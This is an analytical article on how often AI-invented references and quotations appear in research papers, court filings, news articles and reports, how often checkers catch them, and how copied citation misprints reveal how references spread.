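In the largest audit, Zhao and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, mostly dated between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities) and a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central (a free archive of biomedical journals).

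They looked up each title in an index built from two large catalogues of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others weren't academic works or had titles that the software had misread. After a language model removed the non-academic entries and cleaned up the titles, 1.54% remained unmatched. A Google Scholar search then found some of those.

Zhao and colleagues don't count every remaining reference as an invention. Authors cited obscure works and garbled titles long before language models existed, and the unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers use that earlier level as a baseline and count only the rise above it:

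estimated inventions = references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before language models)

As a hypothetical example, if 1% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, the method would count 0.3% of the 2025 references as invented, but it wouldn't identify which ones.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN were invented. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so most of the estimated invented references were in journal articles rather than preprints.

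The estimate rests on the assumption that nothing else raised the share of unmatched references after 2022. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports that assumption. But language models also garble the titles of real papers, so some of the 146,932 references probably point to real works.

### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

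*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and other colleagues (2026), reports the Topaz-led audit of biomedical papers. The audit covered PubMed Central's open-access articles from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

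For each reference with a PubMed ID number, they compared the record for that number with the details in the citing paper. A language model then screened out mismatches with harmless causes, such as an abbreviated title. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of them listed it. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, which put the method's precision (the share of references labelled as fabricated that really were) at 91%. That figure doesn't measure how many fabricated references the method missed.

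In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 0.013% of references, or one in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central in August, or one in 370, which is about 20 times as high.

The most likely explanation is that the *Lancet* audit included only references with a PubMed number. A work that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could be included only if it carried another paper's number. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no number, describing them as mostly websites, books and reports. Invented journal articles would usually have been excluded with them.

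Neither team gives this explanation, but the numbers are consistent with it. Among 100,000 references in PubMed Central, about 77,000 would have a PubMed number, and at the *Lancet* rate about 10 of those would be invented. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 270 of the 100,000 would be invented. The other 260 would have to be among the 23,000 references without a number. That is about 1.1% of them, a plausible rate for a group that contains nearly all the invented references.

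*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and describes the *Lancet* one as covering references with a DOI or a PubMed number, but the *Lancet* letter mentions only PubMed numbers. Including references with DOIs would have brought more invented references into the audit, because models often make up DOIs.

Journalists at *Nature* made a third estimate that also suggests the *Lancet* figure is too low. With the company Grounded AI, they sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Naddaf and Quill report that 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the *Lancet* rate for 2025. It is a minimum because the software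 found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 would be affected.

The *Lancet* audit is therefore better evidence that invented references are increasing than of how common they are. Its filter stayed the same throughout, so the twelvefold rise is probably real, though part of it could come from models attaching PubMed numbers to invented references more often than they used to.

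### What hand-checked conference papers add

Audits of computer science conferences are smaller, but the researchers checked the suspicious references by hand. Xu and colleagues extracted 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers presented at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers audited.

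The 1.07% figure covers more than AI inventions. It includes 136 garbled references to real works, and without those the share of affected papers falls to 0.86%. It also covers several years before chatbots were common. For example, a paper at the 2022 USENIX Security conference, which appeared before ChatGPT existed, cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues went through that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. The yearly share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier rate, more than half of the 2025 cases would have occurred anyway.

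Other conferences started from much lower rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. It found 20 papers with invented references from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The rate was highest, 3.7%, at the last conference of 2025. The study checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the same field, so it probably missed some.

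Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. They found no untraceable or reworded cited titles in 2021, but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and no author had disclosed using it for citations.

One of those untraceable titles did appear on ResearchGate, where researchers can post papers without review. The document had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone uploaded it on the submission deadline for the paper that cited it, and the same account later added 40 similar documents. A reviewer who searched the web for the title would have found something that looked like a source.

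| Source | Publications from 2025 | What counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical articles | PubMed number of another paper, and a title found nowhere | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | A work that didn't seem to exist | At least 1.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | An untraceable work or a badly garbled title | 1.61% |
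| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four high-performance computing conferences | An untraceable or reworded title | 3.7% |

The definitions differ too much to rank the fields. Outside the *Lancet* audit, the results suggest that between 1% and 4% of papers from 2025 contained at least one reference that readers could not trace or would struggle to trace.

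The latest figures were still rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. This doesn't yet contradict the clerical view. That view predicts a decline only after a delay, and authors wrote these papers with models from 2025 or earlier.

### What moderators and journals filter out

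These audits count the invented references that got past screening. To estimate what share of the total that is, researchers also need to check unscreened manuscripts.

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't set out to check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Overall, 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, because rejected manuscripts contained only a small share of all submitted references. That share was about 6% if the 4.5 times and 78.8% figures describe the same period.

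Zhao and colleagues tested whether journal editing and peer review remove invented references by tracing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3% of the invented references were still there, so authors, reviewers and editors had together removed about one in seven.

The 85.3% figure covers only preprints that journals later published, not manuscripts they rejected. Some of the unmatched references were probably real but obscure works that nobody had a reason to remove, so the true share of invented references that survived could be somewhat lower.

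Journals may do most of their filtering by rejecting manuscripts. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion before publication. Both findings could be right if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the references in those they accept. However, some of the software's flags are false alarms, and authors can send a rejected manuscript to another journal.

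An editor who looks for invented references can find many of them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, then checks those by hand. She did not make these checks before 2025.

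A journal's reputation offers limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and the highest in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% and did not fall steadily as impact rose.

Less experienced authors also seem more likely to include invented references. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap had largely closed by 2025 because the first group had begun to publish much faster. The rate of invented references was also higher for authors who worked alone or in small teams, who have fewer colleagues to notice a strange reference.

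### What reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing. Of these, 7 said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it and 5 said they don't check it. The last two groups make up the 76.7% who do not check thoroughly.

When asked what they look for in references, 28 reviewers chose missing related work, and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. Two said they frequently click on a DOI to confirm that a paper is real, 13 said they do so occasionally, and 15 said rarely or never.

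Of the 30 reviewers, 24 (80%) had never suspected a fake reference in a submission, but this alone doesn't show that they were careless. If 1.61% of papers contain an invalid reference, a person who has reviewed 20 papers has a 72% chance of never having received such a paper. Submissions probably contain more invented references than accepted papers do, though, so some of these reviewers must have missed one.

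Reviewers may not see checking references as their job. Of all 94 people surveyed, 91.5% said authors are mainly responsible for checking that references are genuine, and 3.2% said reviewers are. Yet 41.5% said they copy ready-made reference entries into their own papers without checking them. Nobody looks up the cited work if authors trust the entry they copied and reviewers assume the authors checked it.

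*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, by Fang and colleagues, surveyed 203 reviewers about how they choose what to check. The reviewers were recruited from people who had papers at two large conferences in 2026, one on AI and one on how people use computers. Only 3% to 4% of those invited completed the survey, and they may care more about citations than most reviewers do.

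In the survey, reviewers rated how thoroughly they verify seven types of citation to unfamiliar work, on a scale from not at all to almost always. Few said they verify almost all of them, but the survey didn't measure how many citations they verify in each paper. In a separate interview, one reviewer said that a paper might have a hundred citations but only "three to five papers" that really matter to it.

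Reviewers give most attention to citations for a paper's methods and least to those for background and miscellaneous data. The odds of a higher answer on the survey's scale were about 3.6 times as high for methods as for background. The questions were about whether a source supports the claim, which takes longer to check than whether it exists. But a reviewer who never tries to read a background source is unlikely to discover that it does not exist.

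Lack of time was the most common obstacle to checking citations, chosen by 178 of the 203 reviewers, while 88 mentioned unfamiliar subjects and 82 said they had trouble getting access to cited papers. Of the 188 who read their conference's or journal's guidelines, half said the guidelines didn't mention verifying citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Reviewers who knew the guidelines well reported checking more, which suggests that clearer instructions could help, although conscientious reviewers may simply be more likely to learn the guidelines and check citations.

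### How much a spot check can find

Suppose a reviewer has time to look up 5 references, in a paper that lists 40, of which 2 are inventions. A list of 40 is typical, since the median in the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined was 39. If the reviewer picks at random, the chance that the first reference is real is 38 in 40. The chance that the next is also real is 37 in 39, and so on:

P(all five are real) = 38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 ≈ 0.76

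The reviewer therefore has only a 24% chance of finding at least one invented reference. The reviewer would need to check 12 references for a 50% chance and 27, about two thirds of the list, for a 90% chance.

| Inventions among 40 references | Chance that 5 checks find one | Checks for an even chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 24% | 12 | 27 |
| 4 | 43% | 7 | 17 |
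| 20 | 98% | 1 | 4 |

Most affected papers belong in the top two rows. Almost nine in ten of the papers Xu and colleagues found had a single invalid reference. The NeurIPS 2025 papers GPTZero identified had about two each.

Spot checks work well on the rare paper with many invented references. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fabricated. Looking up 5 of those 30 at random would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one fabrication. The paper was still published, so probably nobody checked even a handful beforehand.

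Several reviewers are more likely than one to find an invented reference. If two references in a list of 40 are invented, three reviewers who each check 5 at random have a 56% chance of finding at least one. Dividing 15 different references among them would raise the chance to 62%. It would fall below 56% if they all checked the same few, which is likely when everyone concentrates on the citations that seem most important.

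Which references reviewers check matters as much as how many they check. If the invented references are all in the background section and reviewers check only citations for the methods, they will miss every one. A specialist may notice that a paper supposedly central to the field is unfamiliar. Sakai and colleagues think that, for now, only readers who know the cited work's subject very well are likely to notice an invention. One reviewer told Fang and colleagues that without such knowledge, "90% of the citations can't be verified".

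Together, the surveys and the arithmetic explain why so many invented references survive even if reviewers are not unusually careless. A reviewer who looked up five references in every paper would still miss about three quarters of the papers with two inventions. This supports the prediction, made by those who think the harm accumulates, that professionals check too rarely to catch thinly spread inventions. Telling reviewers to be more careful would help little unless they checked most of each reference list.

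### Whether an invention in the background section matters

Those who see invented references as clerical errors argue that missing one seldom does much harm, because an experiment's results don't depend on its background references. Sakai and colleagues similarly argue that conferences accepted the affected papers for their substance and shouldn't penalise the authors afterwards.

Cabanac, whose own preprint a dental journal garbled, disagrees. He told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with invented references is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts". The comparison is apt if the paper relied on the missing source for something important, such as a dose, a measurement or the choice of a method, but many background citations support very little.

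None of these audits recorded where in the papers the invented references appeared, so nobody knows how many are incidental. The nearest evidence is the higher rate that Topaz found in review articles, which counts against the clerical view because a review's conclusions rest on the works it cites. Sakai and colleagues published a list of the affected papers they found, so other researchers could find the sentence that cites each invented reference and judge whether the argument needs it.

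There is also little evidence that the affected papers are otherwise sound. Sakai and colleagues did not assess their quality, and acceptance is weak evidence of quality when reviewers have so little time. On arXiv, invented references were much more common in manuscripts that moderators rejected, which suggests that manuscripts with invented references often have other faults too. But a tendency across thousands of manuscripts can't show that any particular paper's results are wrong.

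An invented reference can mislead readers even if it is incidental to the paper and the paper's own results are valid. A researcher may read the background section to learn what others have already established, and an invented study there gives them false evidence.

### What happens after publication

Publishers rarely correct these papers. According to The Decoder, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues finished their audit. That leaves about 45 of the 2,810 papers with any response. Topaz told ThePrint, "Most people assume someone is checking, but actual action remains very rare."

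The 98.4% figure partly reflects how new the papers were. If PubMed Central grew at a steady pace, roughly three quarters of the affected papers had appeared since the start of 2025, and some were only weeks old. In most cases, the publisher probably didn't know about the problem. The figure is therefore better evidence that nobody checks papers after publication than that publishers ignore complaints.

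Corrections usually depend on an outsider noticing and reporting the fault. The dental journal corrected its reference to Cabanac's preprint about two months after he commented on PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss published papers. Michał Wójcik, a recent neuroscience PhD graduate in Berlin, used software to find more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs, then checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. All five publishers in the *Nature* analysis said they would investigate the papers the journalists had identified.

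Conference papers have no journal editor to handle corrections, and Sakai and colleagues point out that the responsibility falls largely on authors. The online archive for language technology papers lets authors post a corrected version, but they have to initiate the correction. Even when a reviewer notices an invented reference before publication and asks for a correction, outsiders often can't tell whether the authors fixed the reference in the final version.

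## Whether courts, newsrooms and government offices catch inventions

Peer reviewers gain little by finding an invented reference, but a lawyer who finds one in an opponent's filing can weaken the other side's argument and may recover the cost of checking. News articles and government reports have no opposing party that regularly checks them, so an invention comes to light only if someone with a stake in the matter happens to notice it.

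| Document | Who has most reason to look the source up | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The opposing party | Cost, or a citation on a point they don't dispute |
| News article | The person quoted, or their employer | They may never see the article, and an invented person can't complain |
| Government or consultancy report | Critics, rivals and companies that sell detection software | They have to find the report first, and the publisher can ignore them |

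### How many court cases are known

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions from around the world that deal with false material generated by AI, typically citations to cases that don't exist. The list had 2,334 entries by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To be included, a decision must find or imply that someone relied on such material, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

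Many entries record a warning rather than a punishment. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026, when it had 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

The database can't show what share of inventions courts catch, because it contains only the ones they caught. It also misses decisions that Charlotin hasn't found. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated tools, and Social Science Space notes that he has not openly documented the details. The number of filings with invented material is:

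filings = 2,334 ÷ share that ends up in the database

If that share were 90%, there would have been about 2,600 such filings, compared with about 47,000 if it were 5%. To find the true share, researchers would have to check a random sample of filings, including those that nobody challenged.

Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that the drop was largely due to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". A real decline would support the clerical view.

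The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because some decisions are added to the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but by then it had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries must have been decisions from earlier quarters, so the totals for recent quarters will probably keep rising.

The models haven't improved steadily at legal citation either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. The newest models they tested were from late 2025, so later ones may have improved.

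### When the other side looks

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a prestigious American law firm, admitted in a letter to a New York bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI hallucinations. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors and, according to Legal Cheek, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist.

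Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules to prevent this. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) describes two compulsory training modules and an office manual that told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a separate citation review, which missed the errors. It made about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, some of them for ordinary human mistakes. Both firms could have looked the cases up, but it was the other firm, which stood to gain from finding errors, that found them.

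Courts have begun to strengthen that incentive. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Oregon appeal in which the respondent found several AI errors in the other side's brief. The court ordered the offending lawyers to pay just over $8,000 towards the respondent's legal fees. In a New York case, a defendant who raised false citations only after others pointed them out got nothing.

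Opposing lawyers can miss inventions even when there are many. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court noticed this, but the opposing lawyers didn't (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 and refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

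*Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, explains why a competent lawyer might not check the other side's citations. Many citations support points that nobody disputes. Software can check a whole brief, but a lawyer must still examine each error it reports, and the client pays for that time. In one New York appeal, judges asked the city's lawyer why she hadn't reported apparent fabrications in another party's brief. She replied that she had read the brief but concentrated on a different issue.

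Opposing lawyers look hardest at citations that threaten their client, so an invention on a side issue is more likely to go unnoticed. Opponents also need the means to check citations, and Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases.

Some judges now treat checking the other side's citations as part of a lawyer's job. A Minnesota judge wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. A federal judge in Texas wrote that her busy court had "scant resources" for finding such cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that punishing lawyers whose own filings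 are accurate would be a slippery slope. Denying these lawyers their fees is a milder penalty that still gives them a reason to check their opponents' citations.

### When a judge relies on an invented case

In one tracker's April 2026 figures, 16 of 1,345 known incidents involved a judge, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) of the Georgia Court of Appeals described one such case. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid after notifying her by published notice instead of delivering the papers to her. Shahid had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam hadn't tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court denied Shahid's request in an order that relied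 on two of them.

Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases when she appealed. Lynch's brief didn't address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were to cases that didn't exist or had nothing to do with the argument. In June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It had agreed in July 2024 to hear the appeal, according to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), so the faulty order stood for at least 11 months.

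The trial court's order appeared to be Lynch's own draft, but the appeals court made no finding about who had put the false cases in it. The judges suspected AI but could not confirm it.

Finding an invention in time doesn't always prevent the harm. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), a mother wanted a protective order for her son against his father. The father's closing brief cited a case that didn't exist, and the mother's lawyer told the judge so before the ruling. The judge copied the passage into the ruling anyway, including a missing space between a section symbol and a number. About 17 months later, the appeals court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge. The appeals court didn't say in its opinion whether AI produced the false citation.

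Neither appeals court decided that the original result was wrong. The California judges accepted that real law might have led to the same outcome, but reversed because the ruling had relied "in material part" on a nonexistent authority. The NeurIPS board was less strict about papers with invented references, saying that their content wasn't necessarily invalid. The stricter test suits law because a judge's decision has to rest on real authority.

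A dispute over a dog called Kyra shows how an invention can gain credibility by passing through a court. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the March 2026 appeal opinion. Leslie Munoz didn't want to share the dog with her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. A friend sent her a Reddit article that cited a nonexistent case, *Marriage of Twigg*, and she and her lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, both used the case. Torres's lawyer didn't notice that it was invented. After the hearing, she drafted an order that cited *Twigg* against her own client, and the court adopted it.

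Torres's side did not say that the case was fictitious until at least 11 months after the hearing. Bonar insisted that it was real and supplied a decision date and further references, which were also fictitious. She later explained that she had assumed someone had already vetted the citation, because it was in the court's official record. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. The appeals court agreed that the order relied on fictitious cases but left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had written it.

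Looking up a source is more reliable than asking the person who cited it to confirm it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the opposing lawyers and the judge questioned several citations in 2023. The lawyers who had cited the decisions then submitted what they said were copies of them. According to Charlotin's entry, ChatGPT had written the copies too.

The cases also suggest that inventions are harder to correct when they are caught later. Sullivan & Cromwell could correct its errors by submitting a new motion. Once a judge has signed an order, the losing party has to appeal, which takes months and may fail for reasons unrelated to the invention.

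### Invented quotations in the press

A lawyer receives every document the other side files, but someone misquoted in the press has to come across the article, and usually only that person can be sure the quote is false.

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that it attributed to a blog post. The blogger pointed out that he had never written them, and the site took the article down. Even an accurate paraphrase is misleading inside quotation marks, because readers will take the wording as the speaker's own. In a discussion of invented quotations that month, a commenter on Slashdot (2026) objected to calling quotations fake when they paraphrased what someone had really said.

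The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found several false quotations attributed to its staff in 2025. In June, the news site WinBuzzer attributed one to EFF lawyer Corynne McSherry and linked to an article she never wrote. The same journalist used the quotation again in July and August. When EFF complained, he admitted it was bogus and said he used AI tools for research and citations. He was also the site's founder and editor-in-chief, so his articles may have had no independent editor.

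Larger publications have had trouble too. EFF recounts that *Wired* and *Business Insider* had to remove features by one freelance writer after concerns that AI had made them up. Trade publications that cover the news industry have their own reason to check such articles, because an invented one gives them something to report. One of them, Press Gazette, reported the removals and tried to verify the people named in the writer's stories, but for most of the stories it couldn't confirm those people's details online.

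Invented people are harder to catch than invented quotes from real people, because no one exists to object. In June 2026, EFF listed five nonexistent staff members whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted as experts within two months. After EFF tried to contact it, the site published an article quoting a sixth invented person as EFF's executive director.

EFF could recognise these inventions because the articles named it as the employer. If an article gives an invented expert no employer, or a vague one such as "a London hospital", probably nobody will notice. Known cases therefore probably over-represent people and organisations that follow their own press coverage, and they can't show how often newspapers print invented quotations. The rates at which AI models misquote can't show this either, because editors may remove some errors before publication.

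The consequences for publishers depended mostly on how much they cared about their reputation. The *Arabian Post* removed an article after EFF told an editor that the person quoted didn't appear to exist. WebProNews didn't answer EFF's request for comment about one false quotation, and later published another. EFF couldn't turn to anyone with a judge's power to order a correction or make the site pay for the time spent checking.

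### Government and consultancy reports

Government lawyers face the same scrutiny as private ones when they appear in court. In 2026 a senior prosecutor for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October.

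Government reports don't normally go before a judge or an opposing lawyer. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or semi-official documents. AI fabrications also appear in consultancies' reports, which governments and companies use to make decisions. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, covers hallucinations in a report by one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, and GPTZero's warning that false citations are becoming more common.

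GPTZero, which also searched the NeurIPS papers, sells detection software, so it has a commercial reason to look for inventions and publicise them. Companies like it are useful outside checkers, but they get more attention for exposing a famous firm or a leading conference than for finding the same fault in a local authority's transport plan. An obscure report could influence a decision without anyone outside the office having a reason to read its references.

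Readers who do find an invention also have less power than a litigant. Shahid could ask a higher court to cancel the order against her. Someone who finds an invented study in a policy report can complain or tell a journalist, but the office that published it usually decides whether to reconsider its conclusions. It may be tempted to replace the reference and keep the recommendation. Under the California judges' test, it would first have to ask whether the recommendation had relied on the invented study and, if so, reconsider the decision using real evidence.

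## What copied misprints show about how references spread

How far an undetected fabricated reference spreads depends partly on how often authors copy references from one another. Copying is hard to measure because a correctly copied reference looks the same as one taken from the original work, but misprints make some of it visible. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reasoned that two authors are unlikely to make the same misprint by chance. When many papers share one, most of their authors probably copied it.

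### Why repeated misprints point to copying

Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. It had about 4,300 citations in the database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), and 196 of these contained a misprint. But there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating someone's misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is far too low if only one digit is wrong, because changing one digit gives only 36 other numbers.

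Simkin and Roychowdhury gave a better argument that misprints are copied in their 2004 paper *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. A typical reference can be misprinted in more than fifty likely ways, such as a wrong digit, a missing digit or two swapped digits. If a particular misprint had a 1 in 50 chance, it would appear about 4 times among 196 misprints. To appear 78 times without copying, it would need a probability of about 40%.

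The uneven pattern is stronger evidence of copying than the number of repeats. If 196 authors had each independently made one of fifty equally likely misprints, about 49 different misprints would have appeared, close to the 45 in the data. But each would have appeared about four times, and none would have appeared close to 78 times.

### Estimating the copied share

The calculation uses five quantities:

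- N is the number of citations, here 4,300.
- T is the total number of misprinted citations, here 196.
- D is the number of distinct misprints, here 45.
- R is the probability that a citing author takes the details from the original paper or another trusted source.
- M is the probability that a citing author introduces a new misprint.

The copied share, meaning the fraction of citations that authors take from another paper's reference list, is 1 − R.

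The simplest estimate looks only at the misprinted citations. Of the 196, 151 repeat an earlier misprint, so Simkin and Roychowdhury count their authors as copiers. They give the other 45 the benefit of the doubt:

R ≈ D ÷ T = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

This is too generous, because an author can make a new mistake while copying. To allow for that, they built a mathematical model in which each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. With probability R, the author consults the original. Otherwise the author copies the entry, along with any misprint in it. Either way, the author may introduce a new misprint. The expected number of misprinted citations then grows at this rate:

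dT/dN = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

The first term, M, is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that the author copies an entry that is already wrong and makes no new misprint.

After enough citations, the misprinted share T/N settles at a constant level. From then on T grows in proportion to N, so dT/dN equals T/N. Putting that into the equation and solving gives:

T/N = M ÷ (R + M − MR)

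The model treats every new misprint as distinct, so D = N × M, which puts M at about 1%. Substituting D/N for M and solving for R gives:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22

This still assumes that the misprinted share has had time to settle. In fact it starts at zero, because the first entry anyone can copy is the correct one. Solving the growth equation from that starting point (N = 1, T = 0) gives:

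T/N = (M/x) × (1 − 1/Nˣ), where x = R + M − MR

No simple formula gives R from this, but a numerical search finds a best fit of about 0.17. At that value, the settled share would mean 252 misprints among 4,300 citations. The corrected formula predicts about 195, almost exactly the number in the data. The uncorrected formula ignores the slow start, so it makes authors look more careful than they were.

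| Estimate | Main assumption | R | Copied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct misprints ÷ all misprints | Nobody makes a new misprint while copying | 0.23 | 77% |
| Model with a settled share | Misprints have had time to build up | 0.22 | 78% |
| Model with a correct first entry | Misprints are still building up | 0.17 | 83% |

The model also predicts how unevenly misprints spread. Once the share has settled, the fraction of distinct misprints that appear only once is:

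1 ÷ [1 + (1 − R)(1 − M)]

With R at 0.17, this is about 55%, so more than half of all misprints never spread, even when authors copy four citations in five. How far the rest spread varies widely, because the next author is 50 times as likely to come across a misprint that already appears in 50 papers as one that appears in a single paper.

*Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) shows that copying could make papers famous in the same way. In its model, a scientist cites five random papers and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. Under this rule, about 1 paper in 420 would collect more than 500 citations. That predicts 44 such papers among the roughly 18,500 examined from the journal *Physical Review D*, and the real number was also 44. The match shows that a high citation count doesn't necessarily mean that many people judged a work independently, though it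 doesn't prove that scientists choose papers at random.

### Results from twelve papers

By 2004, Simkin and Roychowdhury had studied twelve papers, which had between 397 and 4,301 citations each. These citations contained 914 misprints, of which 248 were distinct, so the simple estimate of R for the whole set was 27%. For individual papers, the estimate ranged from 12% to 58%.

To find out how much of that spread was chance, they simulated each paper's citation history a million times for each of several values of R. The results were consistent with a single value of about 0.2 for all twelve papers. Their best estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70% to 90% of scientific citations.

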